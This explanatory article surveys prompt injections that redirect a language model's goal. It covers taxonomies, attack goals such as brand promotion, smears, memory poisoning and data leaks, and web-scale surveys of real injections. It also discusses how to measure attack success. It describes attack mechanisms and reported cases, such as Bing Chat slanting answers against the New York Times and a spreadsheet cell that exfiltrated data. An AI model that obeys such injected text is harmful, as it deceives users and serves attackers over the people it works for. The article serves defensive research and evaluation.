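# Prompt injections that redirect a language model's goal: the kinds, and how readily models adopt them

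## What it means to redirect a model's goal by prompt injection

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a large language model, a program that answers requests by continuing text. An attacker, someone neither the user nor the developer trusts, places text where the model will read it, and the model treats that text as an instruction. If the model then works towards the attacker's aim, instead of the user's or alongside it, the attacker has redirected its goal. The aim may be as mild as getting the model to praise a product or as serious as stealing a password.

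Suppose a student asks an assistant which laptop to buy for under £700. The assistant searches the web and opens several reviews. Somebody has added an instruction to one of them for AI systems to favour laptops from a single maker, here called Alder. Human visitors can't see the instruction. If the assistant follows it and recommends an Alder, the attack has worked, and the student sees what looks like ordinary shopping advice.

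### Why data can act as an instruction

The software around the model, called the harness, sends it the student's question along with a system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) and any outside material the task calls for, in this case the reviews. *SoK* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026), a survey that introduces a classification of injections called PIAtlas, represents this context as C = ⟨s, u, d⟩, for system prompt, user message and data. The model should take its instructions from s and u and treat everything in d as material to work on.

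Nothing inside the model enforces that division. The harness joins the parts into one sequence and converts it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model then predicts the next token from all the tokens before it. Markers show where the user's message and a web page start, but they are tokens too, and any token can influence what comes next.

Security engineers often compare prompt injection with SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a command on the database behind it. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, David C argues that the comparison is misleading. Developers can prevent SQL injection by writing queries so that the database engine never interprets the entry as a command, but language models have no equivalent safeguard. If a model is scoring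 CVs, for example, a candidate can hide an instruction to approve the application in their CV, and the model may follow it. David C doubts that anyone will ever fix this weakness completely, and prefers to call the model an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning a component that an outsider can trick into using its privileges on the outsider's behalf.

Developers train models to give less weight to instructions found in data, and they mark outside text to make it easier to recognise. These measures change how likely a model is to obey such instructions but do not rule it out, so researchers report this weakness as the rate at which models obey.

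### Direct and indirect injection

In a direct injection, the attacker is the user and types the text into the conversation. In an indirect injection, a third party plants the text in something the model will read, such as a web page, an email, a file or a stored memory. Direct injections typically harm the developer, whose rules the user is evading, while indirect ones often harm the user, who doesn't know that someone else is influencing the answer.

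Researchers described the direct form first. In November 2022, the same year the term "prompt injection" appeared, Perez and Ribeiro's *Ignore Previous Prompt* (2022) distinguished two attacks on GPT-3: "goal hijacking", which makes the model print a phrase chosen by the attacker instead of doing its job, and "prompt leaking", which makes it reveal its system prompt. Perez and Ribeiro took 35 application prompts from OpenAI's page of examples and put hostile text where the user's input would go. Hijacking succeeded in up to 58.6% of trials in their main comparison and leaking in up to 23.6%. Those models are long out of date, but the terms remained in use. The *Survey of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models Revealed by Adversarial Attacks* (2023) used "goal hijacking" more broadly, for any attempt to turn a model from its original objective to one the attacker wants.

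The indirect form followed in February 2023 with *Not what you've signed up for*, in which Greshake, Endres and colleagues pointed out that earlier work had assumed the attacker was the person typing. They hid instructions in the code of web pages and tested Bing Chat, Microsoft's search assistant, through a browser sidebar that let it read whatever page was open. They also built mock assistants with access to email, search and a simple memory. To avoid harming anyone, they kept their pages off the public web. They published demonstrations but no success rates, because they judged that measuring success across a live, changing conversation needed its own study. They remarked, though, that the first version they wrote of an injection often worked.

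Some cases don't fit neatly into either form. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company's models should behave, gives the example of a user who pastes in an article on productivity without noticing its postscript, which tells the assistant to search the user's email for social security numbers and forward them to a stranger. The text is in the user's message, so the formula of Damianakis and Psounis would make it direct. But a third party wrote it and the user is the victim, and those facts matter more for studying redirection than where the text appears.

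OWASP's *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection*, an entry in a widely used list of software security risks, uses a broader definition that includes injections triggered by accident. In one of its scenarios, a company puts an instruction in a job advert to catch applications produced by AI. An applicant who doesn't know about the instruction triggers it by asking a model to improve a CV for the job.

### Injection and jailbreaking

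A jailbreak is an attack on a model's safety training, the part of its training that leads it to refuse dangerous requests. People often use "jailbreak" and "prompt injection" interchangeably, and OWASP treats jailbreaking as one form of prompt injection. Damianakis and Psounis separate the two, which is more useful here. They distinguish a jailbreak by its purpose, which is to get content that the model's makers trained it to refuse, and an injection by its method, in which the attacker's text overrides instructions from an application or a user.

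If a shop instructs its support bot to sell the shop's own goods and an attacker gets it to recommend a competitor, the attacker has redirected the bot's goal by prompt injection. This breaks the application's rules, but no safety training forbids recommending a competitor, and the same recommendation would be good service in an independent buying guide. A role-play request that coaxes forbidden content out of a model with no system prompt is only a jailbreak, because there is no instruction for it to override. A single attack can be both, for example when a web page makes an assistant produce dangerous material for a user who asked for a summary.

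The distinction affects how to read test results. When Damianakis and Psounis sorted public datasets, they found that 20 of the 24 attack templates in Agent-SafetyBench were jailbreaks aimed at safety training. Such templates mostly measure whether a model refuses harmful requests. A model could refuse all of them and still recommend the Alder, because recommending a laptop is a routine task.

### Who may give instructions

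Model makers try to settle conflicts between instructions by ranking the channels they arrive on. Damianakis and Psounis condensed several vendors' documents into six tiers:

| Authority | Text at this level |
|---|---|
| Absolute | The model maker's fixed rules and safety training |
| Full | The provider's system prompt |
| High | The developer's prompt and most tool definitions |
| Medium | The user's messages and settings |
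| Low or none | The model's own earlier turns |
| None | Web pages, retrieved documents, tool outputs, uploaded files, messages from other agents, automatically saved memory, text quoted inside a user's message |

No vendor has adopted this summary as a standard. Vendors agree on the broad order but disagree on some points, such as how to treat the model's own earlier turns. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for the Claude models names three "principals": Anthropic itself, the operators who build on its models, and end users. People who write web pages are not among them. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, from March 2026, keeps the rule that higher-authority instructions prevail in a conflict.

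OpenAI wants its models to treat any instruction in the bottom tier as information, not as something to carry out. One of its examples is a spam filter that has to judge a comment promoting a cryptocurrency. The comment includes a note to language models saying that it is definitely not spam, but the filter should still classify it as spam.

OpenAI lets users and developers delegate authority to outside text, because an assistant that never obeyed such text would be useless for a good deal of work. A programmer who asks for a new feature expects the assistant to follow the project's README file, even though the file reaches the model as tool output. OpenAI expects the model to use judgement, ignoring instructions that clearly have nothing to do with the task, following those that are clearly intended and low in risk, and asking first when an instruction might be intended but could do serious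 damage. The model should also consider where the text came from. An instruction file in the working directory deserves more trust than a stray file in a downloads folder, and a random web page deserves none. Memory is harder to rank. The table puts automatically saved memory at the bottom, yet *Bad Memory* (Gadgil, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) builds its attacks on the assumption that agents trust memory files as if the user had written them.

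Most of these tests do not rule out the Alder instruction. It concerns laptops, which the student asked about, and following it looks harmless. Its source is the only reason for the assistant not to follow it. The assistant may still use the battery measurements from the same review, and if the reviewer openly praises the Alder, the assistant may weigh that praise as one opinion among several. A biased review can therefore lead to the same recommendation without an injection. The tiers describe intended behaviour, and OpenAI acknowledges that its production models do not yet fully match its specification.

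### Request, delivery and construction

Damianakis and Psounis divide an injection into three parts that many datasets and earlier classifications do not separate. The request, or injected goal, is what the attacker wants the model to do. Delivery is how the text reaches the model, including whether it comes in a page, an email or a file, whether it is in words or in an image, and whether it is visible to human readers. Construction is how the attacker builds the text to get the model to comply. Damianakis and Psounis list six features of construction that can change while the request stays the same: the form of the instruction, its apparent source, how legible it is on inspection, the reason it gives for complying, the situation in which it places the model, and the form of response it demands.

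In the laptop case, the request is to favour Alder. Moving the instruction from the review to an email changes its delivery, and rewriting it to look as if it came from the developer changes its construction. Either change may alter the result, but that wouldn't show whether models are especially willing to promote laptops.

In a 2022 experiment on GPT-3, Perez and Ribeiro kept an injection's target phrase fixed and varied only the wording and punctuation around it. The success rate ranged from 35.7% to 58.6%. When they varied the target phrase, it ranged from 49.3% for a call to violence to 70.0% for a harmless string. Each kind of change shifted the success rate by around twenty percentage points, so a comparison between two goals that also changes the wording around them cannot show which change made the difference.

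Many published attacks combine several techniques. Damianakis and Psounis gathered 444,498 distinct attack instructions from twenty public datasets and labelled 8,663 of them. The median labelled template from benchmarks combined three techniques. They also found that people attacking a live defence in a competition favoured techniques that the benchmarks underrepresent, so a model that does well on a benchmark may have faced an unrepresentative set of attacks.

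Their formal definition makes a related point. Let x be the injected text, R the model's response and O the attacker's objective. The attacker looks for the x that achieves

$$\sup_{x}\ \Pr[\mathrm{Judge}(R, O) = \mathrm{true}]$$

which is the highest probability, over all possible texts, that a judge would find the objective met in violation of the application's rules or the user's intent. It is a probability because a model can answer the same input differently on different runs. A tester can only try some texts. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens there are about 10^250 possible injections just fifty tokens long. Sampling error aside, the success rate of the best text that a tester finds is a lower bound on what a determined attacker could reach. Most attempts do fail: in two public competitions only about 2% of the distinct submissions achieved their objective.

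### Replacing a task and bending it

Injected requests differ in how they affect the user's task. In the early hijacking experiments, the injections replaced it. In the laptop case, the assistant would ignore the student's question and print whatever text the attacker specified. An injection can also add a second task, so that the assistant gives the student honest advice on laptops but also sends the student's address to a stranger.

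Greshake and colleagues distinguish such side tasks from manipulation of the primary task, which is what the Alder instruction attempts. The assistant still compares laptops, stays under £700 and cites its reviews, but it puts the Alder first or leaves out a rival's longer battery life. Attackers also manipulate tasks for many other purposes, from promoting political opinions to spreading false facts. In each case, the assistant still answers the user's question, but the attacker has influenced the answer.

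In demonstrations on Bing Chat, researchers used prompt injection to distort its answers. They told it to avoid answers drawn from *The New York Times*. Bing Chat left the newspaper out of a news summary and, when asked about it directly, replied that the *Times* was known for spreading misinformation. It then searched for supporting evidence and cited an article about the newspaper losing its verification badge on Twitter, which had no bearing on the claim. In other tests, the researchers steered it into giving politically slanted answers and undisclosed advertising. These were single sessions with a 2023 product, so they show that injections can distort answers but not how often this happens.

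A replaced task is easy to notice, since a student who asked about laptops and got a slogan knows that something has gone wrong. A bent task is harder to notice because the answer fits the question and includes citations. Recommending an Alder is a legitimate answer to the student's question, so the model can satisfy both the user's request and the attacker's without open conflict. Automatic checks face the same difficulty. Greshake and colleagues considered using a second model to watch the first one's output without reading its sources. They thought it might catch some scams but miss disinformation and similar manipulation. To spot a slanted summary, the second model would have to read the original pages, which would expose it to the same injection.

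## The goals attackers inject, and what has been found on the public web

Recommending an Alder laptop is only one goal an attacker might give the student's assistant. Testers can't try every goal, and their choice affects the result because models adopt some goals more readily than others. They therefore need a list of the main kinds of goal and some idea of which ones people already plant on real web pages.

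### Six kinds of injected goal

In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) used doctored documents to plant false memories in AI assistants. Their list of attack goals, sorted mainly by what the attacker stands to gain, is a good starting point. The first five kinds in the table concern an assistant's answers. The last concerns agents, which are models that can act through tools such as email or a browser. The examples are invented and harmless.

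| Injected goal | Example | Goals of this kind in the collection |
|---|---|---|
| Promote a brand | Recommend Alder laptops first | 151 |
| Smear a competitor | Warn that laptops from Birch, a rival maker, have weak hinges | 139 |
| Align the user with a belief | Present a later start to the school day as the sensible policy | 132 |
| Discredit an opposing belief | Cast doubt on the research that favours an early start | 140 |
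| Invent a fact about the user | Treat the student as a keen amateur cellist | 138 |
| Make an agent act | Send the student's shopping list to a stranger | 200 |

The 200 action goals fall into four groups. In 45 of them, the agent leaks data, as with the shopping list. In 50, it sabotages the user's work, for example by leaving the last page out of a report. In 60, it misuses a system it can reach, such as by running a program nobody asked for. In the remaining 45, it spreads the attack, perhaps by copying the injection into the next file it writes.

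Pulipaka and colleagues wrote each answer goal as a single sentence about the user, ten to twenty words long. To promote a soft drink, their attacker gets the assistant to remember that the user prefers Pepsi to Coca-Cola, rather than telling it to recommend Pepsi. For a political goal, the attacker gets it to remember that the user supports a flat 15% tax, or distrusts the Federal Reserve's inflation figures. A brand goal therefore looks just like an invented personal fact, such as a credit card debt of $47,000. Pulipaka and colleagues distinguish the two by motive, reserving the "invented fact" category for attackers with no commercial or political interest, such as someone who wants to make a rival company's assistant look bad.

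Anyone who moves the listed goals from memory files to web pages has to rewrite them, so a change in the success rate could come from the new wording. For example, a sentence about the user's tastes makes sense in a memory file but would look odd in a laptop review, where an attacker would more naturally address the assistant or make a claim about the product.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 generated the collection's answer goals from lists of twenty industries, twenty policy areas and twenty kinds of personal detail. This variety matters because a test with a single political subject, such as gun control, can't distinguish a model's resistance to political goals from its caution about guns. Pulipaka and colleagues found commercial goals among the easiest to plant and invented personal facts among the harder ones, so adding more brands to a test set could raise the average success rate without any change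 in the model.

### Distinctions that cut across the list

Two goals that promote the same brand can require very different things of a model. Praising the Alder in one answer is a smaller step than ordering one, or praising Alders for the rest of the year. *The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026) describes injections along nine dimensions of this sort, each with two values, for 512 combinations.

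They label an injection together with the user's task and the system around the model. An instruction in a document is legitimate if the user has asked the agent to follow it, as with the programmer's README file.

Four of the nine dimensions describe the injected text and its delivery: whether the system trusts the source, whether the attacker splits the text over several inputs, whether the user can see it, and whether a person could understand it without decoding. The other five describe the goal. One of these, whether the attacker wants the user's task completed, is similar to the distinction between bending a task and replacing it. The remaining four are worth recording for every goal in a test.

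**Answer-only or state-changing.** An assistant can meet an answer-only goal by altering its reply, for instance by putting the attacker's chosen item at the top of a list, while a state-changing goal needs an action, such as placing an order. Chang and colleagues instead distinguish injections that change which actions the agent takes from those that change only the contents of actions the user has already authorised. If a user tells an agent to pay a bill and an injection swaps in the attacker's account number, they count that as "content-only manipulation". A tester who cares about harm should count it as state-changing, because the money goes to the wrong person.

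Even a plain text reply can have effects outside the conversation. In one reported attack, a user asked a command-line assistant about a customer in a spreadsheet. An instruction in one of the cells made the model add a specially encoded string to its output. The model called no tool, but the terminal program on the user's Mac interpreted the string and sent a network request containing data from other rows.

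An injected goal can be **on or off the user's topic**. If a user asks for a summary of an invoice, an injection that changes the total from $500 to $50 is on topic, while one that replaces the summary with an advert for an unrelated product is off topic. A user's request is goal-adjacent if it concerns the same subject as the injected goal and goal-distant if it doesn't. The student's question about laptops is goal-adjacent to promoting the Alder, and a question about baking bread is goal-distant.

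Attacks that plant false memories need two topic labels, one for the user's request when the assistant saves the memory and one for the request in a later conversation. Chang and colleagues class the attacks in *Hidden in Memory* as off-topic because the user is asking about an unrelated document when the assistant saves the false memory. After the memory is saved, Pulipaka and colleagues start new conversations, half of them goal-adjacent and half goal-distant.

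Some injected goals apply only once, while others last because they change something the agent keeps, such as its memory, preferences or configuration. Deleting the original page may not remove a lasting goal, and the saved rule can look like trusted guidance in a later session even though an attacker wrote it.

Some injections take effect unconditionally, and others only when a stated condition holds. Chang and colleagues recount an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot in which a document about Albert Einstein got the assistant to finish its summary and then ask whether the summary had helped. If the user answered yes or no, the assistant saved a malicious memory. Attackers can also use conditions to keep an attack on topic, for example by telling the model to mention Alders only when somebody asks about laptops. If a tester's simulated user never meets the condition, the tester will record a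 working attack as a failure.

Chang and colleagues examined nine published benchmarks and found that most concentrate on visible, plainly worded, unconditional, one-off attacks. Across all nine, 13% of the possible pairings of categories from different dimensions never occur.

None of the nine dimensions covers the subject of a goal. An injection that promotes a laptop and one that promotes a tax policy can receive identical labels, so a tester also needs the list of six kinds. Crossing that list with the four distinctions gives 96 combinations, which is too many for most budgets. Holding one goal fixed and changing one distinction at a time requires fewer tests.

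### Where published classifications disagree

There is no standard set of categories for prompt injections. Damianakis and Psounis compared 44 earlier taxonomies, standards and labelling schemes and found that some were organised by the attacker's knowledge of the system, others by delivery route or by the damage done. The best-known standards bodies and industry lists share little beyond the division into direct and indirect injection.

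Three surveys of real web pages classified the goals of injections differently. In March 2026, Unit 42, the threat research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, graded injections by the damage they could do. In April, Google sorted them by apparent intent, labelling some categories malicious. The same month, *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) divided them into offensive, defensive and unclear.

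| Injected goal | Khodayari and colleagues | Google | Unit 42 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Praise a business | Offensive | Search engine optimisation, not labelled malicious | Medium severity, or high if the site is a scam |
| Keep AI systems away from a page | Defensive | Deterrence, not labelled malicious | Low or medium severity |
| Make the model write nonsense | Offensive | Closest to "harmless prank" | Low severity |
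| Delete files or a database | Offensive | Malicious | Critical severity |

Unit 42's grades help a security team decide which alert to deal with first, but they are less useful for measuring how readily models adopt a goal. Unit 42 grades a hidden request for glowing reviews of a spa as medium, and a request to recommend a site impersonating a betting company as high. The consequences for users differ a great deal, but in both cases the attacker is asking a model to recommend a business, and the model may have no way to detect that one of the businesses is a fraud.

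The surveys also disagree about which instructions a site owner may legitimately give AI systems. Google regards it as benign when a publisher tells them to add relevant context to their summaries, though it notes that the same technique could add misinformation. Khodayari and colleagues count copyright notices addressed to AI systems as injections if they tell the model to drop its instructions. Many site owners who write such notices are protecting their own work and don't intend to deceive readers, but the notices can still redirect an assistant when its user only wanted a summary.

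None of the three has a category for smearing a competitor or promoting a political belief. Unit 42's medium grade covers attempts to favour the attacker's "narrative in non-financial contexts", which could include politics, but its examples are hiring, reviews and blocking access to pages.

### Companies that plant themselves in an assistant's memory

The best-documented commercial injections are persistent. In February 2026, Microsoft described a practice it calls AI Recommendation Poisoning, in which companies use "Summarize with AI" buttons on their websites to insert instructions into an assistant's memory.

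The trick works because most major assistants accept links that contain a ready-written prompt. When a reader clicks the button, their own assistant opens and receives the prompt as if the reader had typed it. The prompt contains a request for the advertised summary, along with an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend it in future conversations. As with OpenAI's example of the pasted article, a third party has written part of the user's message. The reader could find the text by inspecting the link before clicking, but few people do.

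Over 60 days, Microsoft's researchers reviewed AI-related links in email traffic and found about 50 distinct prompts of this kind, from 31 companies in 14 industries. The industries included finance, health, legal services, software and recipe sites. All the companies were real businesses, and one sold security products. Most of the published examples are instructions to treat a site as an authority or a source for citations. The most aggressive ones add whole passages of marketing copy to the assistant's memory, including product features.

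Microsoft traced the practice to publicly available tools, including CiteMET, a package of ready-made code for adding such buttons to a website. Marketers advertise these tools as a way to "build presence in AI memory". Website plugins can also add the buttons. Microsoft compares the result to adware, unwanted software that keeps showing ads on someone's computer, because the promotion continues long after the user clicks the button.

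Search Engine Land, a marketing trade publication, describes the buttons more favourably, as shortcuts that let readers summarise an article, save it to their assistant's memory or associate a site with a topic. That description is fair when a button's label mentions saving, but a reader who clicks "Summarize with AI" has agreed only to a summary. The web security company Reflectiz reports in *AI Recommendation Poisoning* that it found hidden payloads behind "Ask AI" buttons on marketing and competitor-comparison pages, but adds that most such links are benign.

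Microsoft's figures show that companies are trying this, but it published no success rates and says that results varied between assistants and over time. Several behaviours that people had reported earlier no longer occurred when its researchers tried to reproduce them. Its account also gives more attention to lasting goals. The search queries it offers to security teams look for words such as "remember", "trusted" and "citation", and would miss a button that asked only for a flattering summary.

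### Injections across the public web

Khodayari and colleagues made the most detailed count of injections on web pages. They processed about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, which covered 1.2 billion addresses on 24.8 million hosts (a host is roughly one website). They searched the pages for 3,963 phrases typical of injections, many of which tell a model, in varying words, to ignore its earlier instructions. They also gathered 3,346 captures from Censys and Shodan, two services that scan the internet for connected machines.

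A matching phrase is weak evidence of an injection, because many tutorials and news articles quote injections. The researchers grouped similar matches, inspected samples and reviewed unclear cases individually. They automatically accepted matches in HTTP headers, the technical lines a server sends before a page, because such phrases have no ordinary use there. They confirmed 15,387 of the 31,206 matches. The confirmed matches were on 11,722 pages and 2,042 hosts.

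Only the Common Crawl part can support a prevalence estimate, because the other two sources came from targeted searches. It contained 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages per million, spread across 285 hosts. Site operators placed 81% of the injections. Another 18% came from people supplying content to a platform, such as employers posting job adverts, and fewer than 2% came from comments and other user posts. If an outsider slipped the instruction into somebody else's review in the laptop case, that case would be unusual.

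The next table gives the objectives across all three sources. An injection can have more than one, so the rows add up to more than the total.

| Objective | Injections | Pages | Hosts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disrupt or degrade the AI system | 8,894 | 7,311 | 1,864 |
| Protect data or copyright | 4,093 | 3,358 | 1,795 |
| Reveal that a visitor is an AI | 3,096 | 2,356 | 245 |
| Override instructions, purpose unclear | 2,632 | 1,460 | 121 |
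| Manipulate reputation | 1,521 | 1,257 | 139 |
| Steal data | 13 | 10 | 10 |

Most disruptive injections demand useless output, such as random numbers or one word repeated millions of times. They usually target crawlers, which are programs that collect web pages in bulk. The reputation category, which is the closest to the Alder, accounts for about a tenth of the injections.

The ranking of goals in the collection depends on whether one counts injections or hosts. The largest group, with 1,040 injections, promotes content or products, but it appears on only 35 hosts. Another 542 injections tell the model to cite a page as the authority on its subject, and nearly all of them are copies of one template on a single site. Demands for positive reviews number 502 and appear on 85 hosts, more than any other reputation goal. Another 48 injections, on 23 hosts, promote a job candidate. Across the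 whole collection, 54 templates account for 95% of the injections.

Human visitors would notice few of these injections. About 70% were in places a browser never displays, such as headers, comments in the code and data meant for search engines. When the researchers loaded the remaining pages in January 2026, they found 2,703 more injections concealed by methods such as matching the text colour to the background, and only 236 that were visible. In another 1,583 cases, the text was gone or the page no longer showed it to an automated browser. Among affected pages with an archived copy from a year earlier, 66% already contained an injection in that copy.

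Khodayari and colleagues tested 100 of the injections by asking 13 models to summarise the pages containing them, with each page presented in four formats, for 5,200 runs in all. The models followed the injected instruction in 81 runs, or 1.6%. Models with up to eight billion parameters did so in 8% of runs when they received the page as plain text, while the two closed models, GPT-5.4 and ByteDance's Seed 2.0 mini, did so in 0.6% of runs overall. These rates pool every objective, from random numbers to product praise, so they don't show how well the promotional injections work. Models also have little reason to rank a job candidate or choose a laptop when they are only summarising a page.

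Google also searched Common Crawl for common injection phrases, had its Gemini model judge the intent of each match, and then had people review the results. The number in its malicious category rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. That category covers attempts to steal data or destroy files, so the increase doesn't show that prompt injection in general is growing, although people often cite it as evidence of that. Google lists promotion separately, under search engine optimisation, and gives no growth rate for it. It also published no counts, so the rise could be from 25 cases to 33 or from 2,500 to 3,300.

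Unit 42 reports a different mix from its own monitoring data. Irrelevant output is again the most common goal, at 28.6%, but attempts to destroy data come second, at 14.2%. Khodayari and colleagues found destructive commands in about 1% of the injections they counted. The two used different samples and categories, and Unit 42 doesn't say how many cases its percentages are based on, so neither figure is a reliable estimate of how common such attacks are across the web.

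Injections are far more common in CVs than on web pages. *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026) reports a search of 196,682 real CVs for hidden instructions, which flagged 2,030, or about 1%. In validation, 86% of the detector's alarms were correct, so a few hundred of those flagged may be mistakes, but the researchers still regard 1% as a conservative lower bound. Even allowing for the errors, the rate is about a thousand times the rate for web pages. Job applicants have good reason to expect that a model will read their text, and they have a specific result they want from it.

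### Which goals appear outside the laboratory

Based on these surveys, promotion is a good choice for a tester who wants realistic goals. The injection could tell the model to recommend a product, review a business well, cite a site or hire a person. Smears seem to occur mostly as part of a promotion. One injection in the collection told a hiring model to give one candidate full marks and take five points off everyone else. The request promoting the spa included invented comparisons with its competitors.

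State-changing goals are rarer, and many look like experiments or pranks. Google found only a small number of attempts at data theft, and no significant use of the more advanced methods that researchers had already published. Unit 42 found more serious cases, in which pages tried to make agents donate money, buy running shoes or send $5,000 to a PayPal account. Infosecurity Magazine's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* also describes two campaigns that the security company Zscaler discovered. One posed as software documentation to run a payment scam, and the other impersonated a cryptocurrency service. In both, the attackers first raised their pages' search rankings so that agents would find them.

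None of these surveys reports injections that plant false facts about the user or copy themselves from file to file. So far, such injections appear mainly in laboratory tests. In Microsoft's cases, companies did save claims to an assistant's memory, but the claims were about the companies, not the user.

The surveys have large gaps, and some of these hide injections meant to slant a model's answer. Khodayari and colleagues report that 99% of the injections they found try to override the model's task, but that is partly because they searched for phrases that do this. A hidden note politely asking AI systems to mention the Alder's battery life might contain none of the 3,963 phrases, and the prompts that Microsoft published contain none of them. The search could also miss injections in other languages and in images. Common Crawl leaves out most social media and anything behind a login, and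 a site can show an injection to AI agents while showing everyone else an ordinary page. Web surveys also don't cover private emails or shared documents.

There may be political injections in those gaps, but there is very little evidence of them so far. Neither Google nor Unit 42 describes one, and Microsoft's example of an assistant that takes all its news from one outlet is hypothetical. The closest examples from Khodayari and colleagues are an instruction to adopt an ethical framework set out on the page and another to print a warning about the ethical use of AI. They also list 998 injections that ask for an editorial, with the subject replaced by a placeholder. A page on a disputed political question could also claim to be the only authority on it, and they would probably have classified that as reputation. Researchers slanted Bing Chat's political answers in 2023, so testers have good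 reason to include political goals, but can't yet take realistic examples from the public web.

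## How to tell whether a redirection succeeded

An assistant that recommends an Alder may be obeying the injection, or it might have recommended the Alder anyway. One answer can't show which, so a tester needs many questions and a fixed procedure. The tester first chooses the injected goal, its wording and its placement, then runs the same questions with and without the injection. Before reading any answers, the tester defines what will count as success, then scores them and reports the result with a margin of error.

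### The same questions with and without the injection

The attack success rate is the share of trials in which the model carries out the injected goal. That number is enough for some goals. If the goal is to end every answer with a made-up word such as "quillomar", no model will write the word by chance, so the injection must be the cause when it appears. But models mention real brands and express opinions on their own, so for goals involving these, the tester also has to measure a baseline rate, which is how often the model produces the same output without the injection.

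In a hypothetical example, a tester gives an assistant 200 shopping questions twice, once with clean pages and once with pages containing an injection that promotes Alder.

| | Names Alder with the injection | Doesn't name it with the injection | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names Alder without the injection | 16 | 2 | 18 |
| Doesn't name it without the injection | 80 | 102 | 182 |
| Total | 96 | 104 | 200 |

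The attack success rate is 48%, but the baseline rate is 9%, so the injection added 39 percentage points.

Baselines can be high even for goals that sound extreme. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) re-examined a large jailbreak study that used 160 supposedly harmful requests. Even with no attack, the models in that study "succeeded" on 31% to 52% of them. Some of the requests were harmless, such as one for tips on using adult dating apps, so answering them did not show that a safeguard had failed.

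Clean runs also show how the attack affected the user's own task. In *INFUSE*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) gave agents 40 command-line tasks and ran them both clean and under attack. Comparing how often agents finished the tasks in each condition helps to distinguish an injection that alters the user's task from one that replaces it.

Two more comparisons are easy to add. One is to run the clean questions twice. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) includes a null test of this kind, which compares two samples from the same model, where the true difference is zero. In the invented example, two answers dropped the Alder when the injection was present, probably because models vary from run to run. A second clean run would show how much of this variation to expect. The other comparison uses a page that praises the Alder in ordinary prose without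 instructing AI systems. If recommendations rise as much as they did with the injection, the injection may have worked by persuasion rather than as an instruction.

### What counts as success

"Promotes the Alder" could mean that the answer names it, recommends it, ranks it first or recommends nothing else. The same 200 answers would give a different success rate under each definition. An answer that calls the Alder overpriced and suggests a Birch counts as a success under the first definition, even though it doesn't do what the attacker wanted.

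*What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reviews 76 papers on attacking language models. Five of them developed their own definition of harm, and 23 gave none. Most of the rest borrowed a definition from earlier work or left it to the model doing the scoring. Wan and colleagues recommend stating separately whether the attacked model did as asked and whether its output could do damage.

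For agents, the tester also has to decide whether an attempt counts as a success. Pulipaka and colleagues counted a redirected action as a success if the agent carried it out, tried to, asked for missing details or opened the relevant files. That is a reasonable measure of willingness, but it overstates the damage. Nguyen and colleagues found an average attack success rate of 15.4% using a script that looked for evidence such as changed files, and 19.6% using a language model that read the record of each run. Part of that gap may come from attempts that left no evidence of the kind the script looked for.

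A yes-or-no definition of success rarely suits injections that target the model's opinions. For example, if the injected goal is to favour a later start to the school day, the tester can rate each answer on a scale from strongly against to strongly for, then compare the average rating with and without the injection. This would pick up a small slant across many answers, which a count of outright endorsements would miss.

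### Scoring the answers

String matching searches the answer for particular words. It takes little compute and gives the same result every time. It works well for marker words, and a similar script can check whether an email went to the attacker's address. It works less well for brands, because an answer can describe a laptop without naming its maker, or name the maker only to criticise it.

Wan and colleagues compared a program's judgments with a human annotator's on 1,040 responses to attacks. The annotator counted 48 successes. The program, which treated any response without a stock refusal phrase as a success, counted 68. It missed seven of the annotator's successes and added 27 others. These attacks asked for harmful content, so the exact error rates may not apply to attacks involving brands.

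The usual alternative is a model judge, a second language model that grades each answer. Judges do well when the answer shows obvious signs of the goal. In *PISmith* (2026), a judge agreed with human annotators on 196 of 200 responses to prompt injections. In all four disagreements, the judge accepted a response that the humans considered partial or ambiguous.

Judges do less well on matters of degree. *ASPI* (2026) measures agreement with Cohen's kappa or a close variant, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. In one of its more ambiguous test conditions, the judge and the humans reached 0.87 on whether an injection had succeeded, but averaged only 0.54 across ratings of how well the agent had served its user. The humans agreed with one another no better, at 0.80 and 0.51. Similarly, Pulipaka and colleagues found that their judge of actions was right in 78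 of 80 cases, while their judge of how much a false memory had influenced an answer, on a scale from 1 to 4, reached a weighted kappa of 0.73 against human ratings. Judging a slanted laptop recommendation is closer to rating degree of influence than to checking an action.

To get a success rate from graded ratings, a tester also has to choose a cutoff, which can change the rate a great deal. Using one judge's ratings from 1 to 5, Wan and colleagues got a success rate of 4.6% when they counted ratings of 3 or higher and 1.3% when they counted only 5s. Changing the scorer reversed a comparison between two Llama models. One classifier gave success rates of 4.4% for Llama 2 and 1.9% for Llama 3, while another gave 3.5% for Llama 2 and 7.7% for Llama 3. The human labels showed little difference between the two models.

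*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports the worst results for judges. It compares four judges with 6,642 human labels on the output of attacked models. On a balanced sample, the judges were right only slightly more often than a coin flip, and they were sometimes wrong even when they agreed almost unanimously. But people labelled only outputs that an earlier judge had flagged as harmful. This removed most of the easy cases, such as plain refusals, so the judges would probably do better on a full set of answers. Unreliable judging is most concerning for attacks that generate many answers and keep the one a judge scores highest, because this selects for the judge's mistakes.

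Chouldechova and colleagues show how such errors change a success rate. Let α be the true rate, TPR the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and FPR the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. On average, the measured rate is

$$\text{TPR}\cdot\alpha + \text{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha)$$

In one example, attacks succeed half the time on each of two systems, and the judge is right 80% of the time on both. But the measured success rates are 60% on the first system and 46% on the second, because the judge's errors are mostly false alarms on the first and mostly misses on the second.

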